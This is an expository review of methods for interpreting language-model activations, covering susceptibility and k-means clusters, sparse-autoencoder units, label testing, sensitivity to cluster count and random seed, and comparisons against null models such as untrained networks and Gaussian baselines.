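Researchers can group tokens by properties other than their activations. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered what they call susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a very small open model. A susceptibility measures how a part of the network responds when one particular continuation becomes slightly more common in the training data. For a context x, a next token y and an attention head C (one of the components that move information between tokens), it is

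χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is over many slightly altered copies w of the model's weights. φ_C(w) is a quantity that depends on the head, ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on the token y after x, and L(w) is the average loss. Each token in context gets one such number per attention head, and these numbers form its susceptibility vector.

These vectors are not activations, so a cluster of them does not account for any particular share of activation variance. A cluster may still show which tokens the model handles similarly. Gordon and colleagues argue that two tokens should have similar vectors when they follow their contexts for similar reasons.

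Researchers found 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in context and describe them as interpretable. Their algorithm links each vector to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with many links inside and few leading out, so it doesn't assume that clusters are round. One cluster contained left brackets in mathematical functions, and another contained words such as "thus" and "therefore". Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis appeared in separate clusters, as did full stops used as decimal points and at the ends of sentences.

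Half of the clusters matched a unit in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods used different data and different models. The unmatched half may be structure that the autoencoders missed, structure that the two models don't share, or artefacts of the clustering. Gordon and colleagues could describe the unmatched clusters too, so the lack of a matching unit is a poor guide to whether a cluster can be named.

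### Unreadable components with readable combinations

People and models usually label one cluster, unit or component at a time, which can make variance look more obscure than it is. Suppose one component is positive for past-tense verbs and names, and negative for prepositions and numbers. A second is positive for past-tense verbs and prepositions, and negative for names and numbers. Neither has a sensible name on its own, but the two signs together identify which of the four kinds a word is. A word that is positive on both, for example, is a past-tense verb.

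Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found examples of this in data. They took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from a collection of children's stories, recorded which words followed which contexts, and extracted the main components of the resulting table. They did the same with Wikipedia text. According to their theory, a model trained to predict the next word arranges its representations along these components.

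The individual components were not interpretable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then grouped words by their signs on the first five to seven components, which gives 32 to 128 possible groups. Within a group, they looked at the 40 words with the largest values on these components. Some groups had clear descriptions, including past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in the Wikipedia text. As they added components one at a time, broad groups of verbs split into past, present and continuous forms.

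They also found readable groups among GPT-2's output vectors. Each word has one fixed output vector, so these vectors don't vary with context as activations do. The examples show that combinations can be readable when their parts are not, but they don't show how often this happens. A person who looks through 128 groups of common words will probably find some that make sense.

### Whether a label predicts anything

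A label can fit the examples someone used to write it but not the rest of the cluster. The most thorough tests of this have been on autoencoder units, but clusters have the same problem, with an example's closeness to the centroid corresponding to how strongly it activates a unit.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each unit from 40 short examples. They tested each label by asking a second model to use it to distinguish 100 new texts on which the unit was active from 100 on which it was not. The active texts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the unit's activation range, from weakest to strongest.

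Labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific. They were good at ruling out texts on which the unit was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the whole range covered more of the weak activations, though some became too broad to be useful. Researchers who write and test a label using only the top examples never see the weaker activations it misses. The 20 snippets per cluster in the Qwen experiment have the same limitation.

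BERT's clusters give another reason to look beyond a cluster's centre. Dalvi and colleagues tried to add new words to their labelled clusters by assigning each word to the nearest centroid, but this worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the labelled clusters did better, with 75% precision on words it had not seen. Some members also fit their label badly. One cluster of female roles, such as "Granny" and "Nanny", included "housekeeping" from a sentence about a welfare office's finances. Dalvi and colleagues saw this as a sign of gender bias in BERT, but "housekeeping" may have been there only because it resembles "housekeeper".

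A label can also score well in a balanced test but predict membership poorly. Suppose a label correctly classifies 90% of a cluster's members and 90% of non-members. If the cluster contains one token in 64, only about 12% of the tokens that fit the label will be members. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical autoencoder unit is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, only about one in 1,100 of the contexts that fit an equally accurate label would activate the unit, so an auditor who searched text by label would find almost only false positives.

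Methods of scoring labels also disagree, so a unit can count as well labelled under one and badly labelled under another. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate labels for 81 units on a four-point scale, and compared their ratings with five automatic scores. The closest match was a test in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked in a text, which had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings. The test described above, which checks only whether a text activates the unit, reached 0.59. A score based on the similarity of label and text, as measured by a small language model, reached only 0.32.

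Some units have low scores because their labels describe the texts that activate them, when their effect on the model's output would be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one such unit that made the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern.

People can also find a cluster coherent but learn little from it about what the model will do. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, using models that classified film reviews, online comments and news articles. Annotators tried to work out the model's prediction from pictures of the words in a cluster. They succeeded 54% of the time with ordinary clusters. Guessing between two answers, such as a positive or negative review, would succeed 50% of the time.

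The annotators did better, at 78%, with groups from a method that Garg and colleagues developed. This method also assigns each activation to one of a fixed set of vectors, but it learns the vectors by using them to reconstruct a later layer's activations. Language-model judges ranked its groups first in about two thirds of comparisons. Garg and colleagues were testing their own method, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation. Still, the low score for ordinary clusters suggests that a group of words can have an obvious theme that has little to do with the model's decision.

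### New words for concepts without names

Some clusters may lack a label because no word for the concept exists. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt and his colleagues describe a way to name such a concept and have the model explain it. Their method, neologism learning, adds a new word to the vocabulary. The model receives each word as a vector, and they train only the new word's vector, using examples of the concept.

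In one experiment, the researchers used examples to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to answer in one very short sentence when a request contained the new word. When they asked the model for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". This looked like a mistake, since they had expected something like "concise". But when they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with a few clipped words. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style. The "lack answer" request also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

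In this second step, researchers put the proposed description back into a prompt and see whether it produces the same behaviour, which is a stricter test than asking whether the label sounds right. The test can also show that a label is good for controlling the model but poor for telling a person what the model has learned, as "lack" was.

The model can also write longer descriptions. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show a complete lack of understanding. In another attempt it mentioned truncated sentences and random characters, although an incorrect answer can be fluent and complete. Hewitt's examples are styles of answer rather than clusters of activations, but the texts in an unnamed cluster could perhaps serve as training examples in the same way. Hewitt cautions that nobody has yet established when models can describe what they have learned from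 examples.

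## Changing the number of clusters, the method and the random seed

Researchers label the clusters they get, and a different number of clusters, algorithm or random seed would have given them different clusters. We need to know how much the clusters depend on these choices before we treat the labels as facts about a model.

### Scoring the agreement between two partitions

Researchers usually compare two partitions with the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs of points. It counts the pairs that share a cluster in both partitions, then corrects for chance:

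ARI = (N − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

Here A is the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first partition, B is the number that share one in the second, N is the number that share one in both, and T is the total number of pairs. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose one partition divides six points into (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and another divides them into (1, 2) and (3, 4, 5, 6). Then A is 6, B is 7, N is 4 and T is 15, which gives an index of 0.32. Only point 3 has moved, but this changes whether it shares a cluster with each of the other five points.

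If a fraction p of the points in large, equal clusters moves to clusters at random, the index is about (1 − p)², not the fraction that stays in place, 1 − p. An index of 0.69 would then correspond to about 17% of the points moving. Merging or splitting whole clusters also lowers the index. With ten equal clusters, merging two and splitting another in half gives 0.87. The index alone does not show which kind of change occurred.

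### More clusters and fewer

Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing k before they compared clusters from BERT and six other models with linguistic categories. In the elbow plot, the error kept falling without a bend as k rose, until many clusters contained fewer than five words. The silhouette score was best at ten clusters, which they considered far too few. They then tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and settled on 1,000 by judgement, but acknowledge that it may not be the best value.

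Very small clusters inflate the share of clusters that match a known category. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". If a fifth of all words were adjectives, two random words would both be adjectives 4% of the time, but 20 random words would almost never reach the 90% needed for a match. A larger k tends to produce smaller clusters, so it can raise the share of matched clusters even if the model hasn't changed.

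Sajjad and colleagues report that their findings are not sensitive to the number of clusters, because they got similar results with 600 clusters and with 1,000. The trend across layers stayed the same, with word fragments prominent in the lower layers and grammatical categories in the higher ones. The trend also held in a sample of rarer words. This is decent evidence for the trend, but comparing 600 clusters with 1,000 is a weaker test than comparing two independent clusterings. Their hierarchical method reaches 600 clusters by merging some of the 1,000, so at least 200 of the 600 must be unchanged.

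Abrahao repeated his analysis with k = 10, 20 and 50 categories of next token, and his broad conclusions held. His conclusion about the share of variance due to context could not have changed, because that share depends only on which token comes next. Changing k can only move variance between the other two parts of his split. He also restarted k-means from different random centres and found an average adjusted Rand index of 0.76, which he describes as stable. Moving about one token in eight at random would give the same agreement. This index measures only the effect of restarting, not the effect of changing k.

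The tree of clusters from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grows from 64 clusters to 2,048 by repeatedly splitting clusters in two. As the number increased, one group, the nouns, split first into physical things and social or abstract ones, and each half then split again along lines a person might have chosen.

The first split of the verbs made less sense, since the same common verbs fell on both sides. After further splits, one of the 2,048 clusters consisted mainly of "was" and "were", but other occurrences of "was" had fallen on the other side of the first split and could never join that cluster. The first split may have followed some feature of the context that isn't obvious from the words, or it may have been arbitrary, since the procedure had to split every cluster in two whether or not it contained two groups.

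The decoy test can't show which level of the tree is best, because the judge picked out the real set of snippets almost every time with 64 clusters and only slightly more often with 2,048.

### Ten families of emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, clustered averaged activations instead of individual ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which the model's activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

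Sofroniew and colleagues ran k-means on the 171 emotion vectors with various numbers of clusters and presented the result for ten, where they found the groups interpretable. One group contains joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and another anger and hostility. Because they tried several numbers and presented one that gave interpretable groups, the interpretability is weak evidence that the model has ten families of emotion. They don't claim that it does, and they treat the clusters as a sanity check on the vectors.

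Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with the same 171 words, story design and number of clusters, and again used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the stories. Across 50 random seeds, pairs of partitions of Gemma's vectors had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.686 and a minimum of 0.467. Hollowell takes the average to mean that about a third of the assignments change from seed to seed, but randomly reassigning about 17% of the emotions would be enough to produce it.

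Gemma's partitions of the emotions had an average agreement of 0.660 with the published partition for Claude, about as close as their agreement with each other. The clusters alone therefore show little sign of any difference between the two models beyond the effect of the seed. The seed that Hollowell used for the detailed results gave a partition with a lower agreement, 0.547, so a study using only that seed would have made the models look more different than they are.

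The families for joy, anger and fear were the most stable. The emotions that changed family most often included "infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored". "Infatuated" has one fairly close neighbour, "aroused", and is only weakly similar to everything else, so it has no obvious family. The similarities themselves do not depend on the seed, because they are calculated without clustering. "Afraid" and "scared", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.987 in every run.

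Hollowell also measured how tight each family was by counting how many of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same family. The anger family scored 95%, and a small family of words for tiredness scored 28%, the lowest score given. But the tiredness family has only four members, so each can have at most three neighbours from its own family, and the highest possible score is 30%. On this evidence, the tiredness family is about as tight as it could be.

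### Thousands of clusters against ten categories

Ten categories of next token account for 8.7% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. In an informal experiment on the same model, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87%, after a correction to the variance formula. K-means represents each activation by a single centroid. Many autoencoders explain more than 90%, but with many units active at once. In a similar trial on GPT-2, 3,072 centroids explained about 87%, and an autoencoder with 32 active units explained about 95%.

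The autoencoder's advantage is modest given how much longer its code is. Identifying its 32 active units out of 3,072 would take about 253 bits, compared with fewer than 12 for one centroid.

The number of clusters explains only part of the gap between 8.7% and 72–87%. In the larger of Abrahao's two samples, which covered 24,403 different next tokens, ten categories accounted for 7.1% of the variance in Pythia-70M. Giving every token its own category created more categories than the k-means experiment had clusters, but raised the share to 17.1%, still far below 72%.

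The basis for grouping activations matters more. Abrahao's scheme sorts activations by the word that follows, so even identical activations can fall into different categories. K-means sorts them by their positions in the space, so its clusters can reflect the current word, the topic or anything else that affects those positions.

The layer probably matters little here. The k-means experiment used layers 3 and 4 of a six-layer model, close to the second-to-last layer that Abrahao used.

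A few dominant directions could account for much of the rest. If the activations were an isotropic Gaussian in 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters could explain at most 3.7% of the variance. They could explain 72% only if the Gaussian had no more than 15 dimensions. The real activations must therefore have most of their variance in relatively few directions, or form genuine clusters, or both.

Unusual positions in the text could have this effect. The experiment used passages of 128 tokens. Suppose the first token of every passage had an activation at a squared distance of 1,000 from the others, and the others had a variance of 2 around their own mean. Two clusters would then explain about 80% of the total variance. Next-token categories would capture almost none of that variance, because nearly any word can come second in a passage. Delisle and Tan's work shows that variance can be this concentrated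 in some models, but does not establish that it is in Pythia-70M.

The researcher who ran the experiment concluded that it was not evidence for or against autoencoders, and suspected that the autoencoders in the comparison were weak. This seems right. But the experiment does show that explaining 80% of the variance does not by itself indicate that activations are sums of many sparse features, since a method that allows only one feature at a time can do the same.

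### Methods that leave points unassigned

K-means puts every point in a cluster, whereas HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, can leave points out. HDBSCAN links nearby points in dense regions and builds a hierarchy of clusters by gradually lowering the density required. It keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of densities and labels points outside them as noise. Instead of k, the researcher sets the minimum cluster size and how dense a point's neighbourhood must be.

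Team Steer applied HDBSCAN to sparse autoencoders in *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*. They clustered the units' learned directions, one point per unit, so their results do not give a share of activation variance. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, the algorithm labelled more than 90% of the units as noise. In GPT-2 Small, the best layer had about 35% of its units in clusters.

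The clusters that did form were easy to describe. One contained 17 units for compass directions, including several each for north, south, east and west. Another contained units for the days of the week and one for "yesterday". A third mostly concerned cooking, although the automatic labels for some of its units referred only to punctuation or numerical values.

"Noise" here means only that a unit has too few close neighbours. A unit that responds to a single chemical element might have no close neighbours in the dictionary and still have a clear meaning. K-means would have assigned every unit to a cluster, so the 90% labelled as noise would have disappeared from the results without being any better understood. Team Steer also tried k-means and hierarchical clustering, with mixed results.

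Another way to avoid averages is to represent each group by an actual data point, called an exemplar. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) applies this idea to the study of neural networks. In the simplest exemplar methods, any point farther than a chosen radius from every existing exemplar becomes a new exemplar. The analyst still has to choose a scale, but sets a radius instead of k. In data that fill d dimensions evenly, halving the radius multiplies the number of groups by roughly 2 to the power d, so a small change in the radius can have a larger effect than a deliberate change in k.

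### Dictionary size as a choice of scale

The dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder plays much the same role as k. A larger dictionary often has several specific units where a smaller one has a single general unit, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The 17 compass units may be an example. Team Steer suggest that clustering the units of a large autoencoder reverses the splitting and recovers something like the units of a smaller one.

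Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general unit detects. Suppose a small dictionary has a unit that is active on any European city, and a larger one adds a unit for Paris. Training favours codes with few active units, so the Paris unit's direction may come to include the direction for European cities. The Paris unit is then enough to represent "Paris", and the general unit stays inactive there. Researchers call this feature absorption. The label "European city" still looks right on most examples, but an auditor who relied on that unit would miss Paris.

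If larger dictionaries only split general features into finer ones, we might hope that enlarging them would eventually give a complete list of basic features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested this in two ways.

One test, called stitching, transfers units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these units could replace units in the smaller autoencoder that behaved similarly. Others improved its performance when added, so the smaller autoencoder was missing information as well as being coarser.

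The other test is for whether the units of a large dictionary are basic. It trains a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first, so that each direction becomes a combination of a few others. A unit for Marie Curie, for example, might combine directions for physics, France and famous women. An autoencoder will produce combinations like this for any set of vectors, so finding one is weak evidence that a unit isn't basic. More convincingly, the parts often corresponded to units in a smaller autoencoder trained separately on the language model.

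A small dictionary can omit features, and a large one can fuse several into a single unit. Leask suggests either looking for basic units another way or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Someone summarising a document's subject may want a few thousand general units, while someone searching for a rare planted behaviour needs more, though neither dictionary would be the list of units the model itself uses.

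### Different seeds, different units

Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 units and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models, two data sets and several kinds of autoencoder. They conclude that the units are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and should not be read as a complete list of features the model uses.

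Autoencoders with a penalty on unit strengths were more stable than those that keep only the largest few strengths, even when the number of active units was similar. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty to keep strengths from shrinking. Dropping it may improve reconstruction but make individual units harder to reproduce.

The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed across several layers and levels of sparsity, although it compared only two seeds. This need not conflict with the later finding, because training runs can reach the same error and the same number of active units while learning different directions, just as two runs of k-means can explain nearly the same share of variance with different cluster boundaries.

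Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each unit in an autoencoder would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained one. The stable units carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable units each contributed little, and most responded to rare, superficial features of the text, such as particular spellings.

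The unstable units, however, tended to lie in small subspaces that reappeared from seed to seed, so they were not simply noise. The individual directions within those subspaces differed. Suppose part of the activation varies in a plane with no preferred direction. One autoencoder might describe it with two perpendicular axes, and another with the same axes turned by 45°. Both can describe every point in the plane, but each axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its closest match in the other set. In four dimensions, two equally good sets of perpendicular axes can have no match better than 0.5. A comparison of individual units would then show nothing in common, although both autoencoders had learned the same space.

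Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with known features and found that autoencoders could recover the subspace without recovering the same units. This makes the 30% figure less alarming as a measure of how much structure autoencoders find. It is still a problem for anyone who interprets individual units, because training with a different seed may produce a different axis from the one they labelled.

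The finding that unstable units contribute little should also be interpreted carefully, because a rarely active unit has little effect on the average error whatever it represents, and many weak units can matter together. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would do better to train several autoencoders and compare the subspaces they find than to discard every unit that appears in only one autoencoder.

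### A claim of two clusters

A recent dispute shows how much results can vary with the rule used to choose k, even on the same data. The dispute is about embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the text of finished answers, and not about the activations of the models that wrote those answers.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They took this as a sign that models are converging on the same ideas. Their evidence included a plot of the first two principal components.

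Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, collected new answers from 15 models on time and 11 other topics, with 750 answers per topic. Two principal components captured only 25–41% of the variance, so a plot of them leaves out most of the differences between answers. They then chose the number of clusters in three ways:

- The BIC, applied to a model in which clusters are round patches on a sphere.
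- HDBSCAN.
- The eigengap, which links each answer to its nearest neighbours and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting network to estimate how many loosely connected parts it has.

They repeated the analysis on 2,150 answers about time from 43 models. Jiang and colleagues had supplied these answers, which were a different set from the one used for the original plot.

| Rule | New answers, range over 12 topics | Answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues |
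|---|---|---|
| BIC, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| BIC, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Eigengap | 4–23 | 4 |

Every rule chose more than two clusters, except under deliberately coarse settings of HDBSCAN and the eigengap. The rules hardly agree otherwise, and the BIC found about ten times as many clusters in the supplied answers as the eigengap did. The BIC's large numbers are weak evidence against two clusters, because it tends to divide any group that isn't round and could return dozens of clusters even if there were only two kinds of metaphor.

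The text of the answers is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what time was compared to in each of their 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers made several comparisons. In the supplied answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Weaving, the second of the two claimed clusters, was therefore very small, and it was not the second most common comparison.

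Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. They calculated an effective number of comparisons, which would be two if two comparisons were equally common. It was 1.86 among answers that offered a single metaphor, because rivers were so dominant. Selecting the number of clusters by BIC still gave at least 20 for every topic, so many of these clusters probably separate river metaphors by wording or style.

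## Comparison with data and models that have no learned structure

Clusters that reappear with a different seed or a different k may still come from the method or the text rather than from anything the model learned. To check, researchers run the same analysis on a null model, meaning data or a network that lacks the structure in question. If they find similar clusters or equally readable features in the null model, the original result is not evidence that the language model learned them.

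*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. Several principal components of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. At that threshold, 100 tests on pure noise give about five false positives, and a standard correction removes most of them. The correction does not help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Detecting that problem requires a comparison with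 such a network.

### What each null model preserves

| Null model | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the size of each group | Any link between a point's position and its group |
| Gaussian points with the same covariance | The mean, and the variance along every direction | Gaps, curves and any other departure from a single Gaussian cloud |
| Untrained network | The text, the architecture and, usually, a consistent vector for each token | Everything the network learned |
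| Randomly chosen directions | The number of directions and the dimension of the space | Any fit between the directions and the activations |

Shuffled labels are the easiest null model to beat. K-means puts nearby points together, so its groups are tighter than shuffled groups even when the data has no clusters. Beating this null model is therefore little evidence that clusters exist.

A more restricted shuffle can be much more informative. Abrahao found that more common categories of next token have means closer to the overall mean, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 across 14 models. But frequent tokens tend to lie closer to the mean anyway, so almost any grouping would show some correlation. When he shuffled category labels only among tokens of similar frequency, the average correlation was still −0.44, about 70% of the original. The real correlation was stronger than the average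 shuffled one in 13 of the 14 models, so the categories probably have a modest effect beyond that of token frequency.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, such as randomizing the weights in one block of layers, using a partly trained copy of the model, or rotating the activations at random. Rotation would not test k-means clusters, because it leaves all distances unchanged and k-means would find the same clusters. It is better suited to testing claims about individual entries of the activation vector.

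### A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance

Abrahao had previously found that k-means clusters were much better separated than shuffled groups, and cited this as evidence of learned structure. His measure divides the variance inside the groups by the squared distance between their means, so a lower value means better separation. The real points were the mean activations for each next token. He then computed the measure for Gaussian points with the same covariance. The table shows how many times better the k-means groups scored than shuffled groups.

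| Tokens clustered | Real activations | Gaussian points |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 20–31 times | 12–25 times |
| About 25,000 | 703–865 times | 458–769 times |

The Gaussian points contain no linguistic structure, yet their ratios are 57–92% as large as those of the real activations. Abrahao had obtained ratios of up to 700,000 with a measure that also depended on vector length.

The ratios in the hundreds mostly reflect the number of tokens. The means of shuffled groups nearly coincide, and the squared distance between them is inversely proportional to group size. Increasing the number of tokens from 500 to 25,000 makes each group about 50 times larger, which by itself would raise the ratio about 50-fold. The ratio actually rose roughly 30-fold.

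Abrahao points out that this null model is strict. Real categories that lie far apart create directions of high variance, and the Gaussian cloud has those directions too. He therefore treats the excess of 1.1–1.75 as a lower bound on learned structure.

The control is so strict that even distinct groups can exceed it by only a modest factor. Suppose 100-dimensional data contain two equal groups, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, whose centres are 6 apart. The groups hardly overlap. A Gaussian with the same covariance has a variance of 10 along the line between the centres, and k-means cuts it into halves whose means are about 5 apart. On Abrahao's measure, the real groups do better than the Gaussian halves by a factor of only about 1.45. An excess in Abrahao's range is therefore compatible both with quite distinct groups and with a single cloud that is not quite Gaussian. The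 control removes the evidence for separate clusters, but it does not show that there are none.

The same control can fail in models where a few entries of the activation are enormous. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) drew random directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. The 95th percentile was 0.26 in OLMo-3, but 0.90 in a Llama model and 0.995 in a Qwen model. In the latter two models, the huge entries dominate the covariance, so nearly all the random directions point the same way and no real pair could look unusually similar by comparison. The paper corrects for this by first dividing each entry by its standard deviation, leaving out the special tokens that produce the extreme values.

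### Untrained networks

Abrahao reports that untrained models show about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones, but his training curves show that the ratio varies widely between models. The ten categories' share of the variance grows about 50-fold over training in OLMo-2, but less than fourfold in the Pythia models.

The results from the Gaussian and untrained controls are compatible. Training may spread activations out along directions that separate kinds of word, without leaving gaps between those kinds. An untrained network would not spread them out this way. The category share would then rise during training, even though Gaussian data could produce similar clusters.

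Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders with 32 active units on the residual stream at various layers. They did this for five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
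- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen units, then used the labels to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. Only the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance. The autoencoders also explained similar shares of the variance in trained and random networks. The gap in label scores was larger in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated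 trained from random one-layer networks.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations and leave open which matters more. The first is that the text already has the structure autoencoders are designed to find. Most words are absent from most positions, so the input vectors are sums of a few items from a large set. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, which an autoencoder may still be able to recover.

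The second explanation is that random networks create sparsity themselves. Heap and colleagues passed dense Gaussian data and sparse data through a small random network and trained autoencoders on each output. The autoencoders did nearly as well on the output for dense data as on the output for sparse data, although the two kinds of data differed clearly at the input.

Scores were near chance with fresh random vectors, which suggests that consistent token vectors account for much of the readability. The units' behaviour also supports this, since most units in random networks responded to one token or a few. One unit in a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama labelled it as nouns for those with authority over something. In the trained network, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of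 these had accurate labels. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have learned something from trained models.

According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues also discuss contrary evidence from models trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare, while useful concepts in chess can be common.

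Some measurements do distinguish trained from random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high label scores for autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2, but none of the units recurred when they changed the autoencoder's seed, whereas many units from the trained model did. This is slightly surprising if the units mostly track single tokens, since the tokens are the same for every seed. Perhaps each autoencoder covers a different subset of them.

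*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that looks for features in small sets of the activation's own entries, without an autoencoder. The method scored 0.76–0.84 on three trained models and 0.60–0.68 on untrained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the above-chance scores on untrained models to similarities between input vectors that remain when the weights are random. A search that proposed its own features found none among 200 candidates in untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma. It found one in untrained Mistral, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", and had no coherent meaning. The control used only one random seed, but it shows that a method can produce readable features from trained models without producing them from random ones.

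The untrained control would also be useful for the decoy test on Qwen's clusters, because repeated words might let the judge pick out the real cluster even in an untrained Qwen.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A comparison can also leave the language model unchanged and randomize part of the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on Google's Gemma 2 2B and restricted what the autoencoders could learn in three ways. The first baseline gave each unit a fixed, random direction and learned only the rule for activating it. The second gave each unit a fixed, random pattern to respond to, and learned the directions and activation thresholds. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

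With 160 active units, an ordinary autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen one, 60% for the one with fixed response patterns, and 58% for the one with fixed directions. Labels for the soft-frozen units were nearly as accurate as labels for ordinary ones (0.88 compared with 0.90). When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best unit to detect a concept such as sentiment, an autoencoder with fixed random directions matched the ordinary one at 0.70. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, one may match the concept by chance.

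The 58% of variance explained by random directions is less impressive than it sounds, because listing which 160 of 73,728 units are active takes about 1,640 bits. Under rate-distortion theory, that many bits could explain up to 63% of the variance of an isotropic Gaussian in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even before counting the units' strengths. It is more useful to compare the 58% with the 85% explained by learned directions, which suggests that learning the directions contributes a good deal.

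The soft-frozen results are weaker evidence than they look, because those directions are far from random once training ends. Two independent random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, which is enough to respond strongly to the feature. The near-ties in variance explained and label accuracy come from this version. The fully random versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and on a test of editing facts in the model. On the editing test, they scored about 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary autoencoders.

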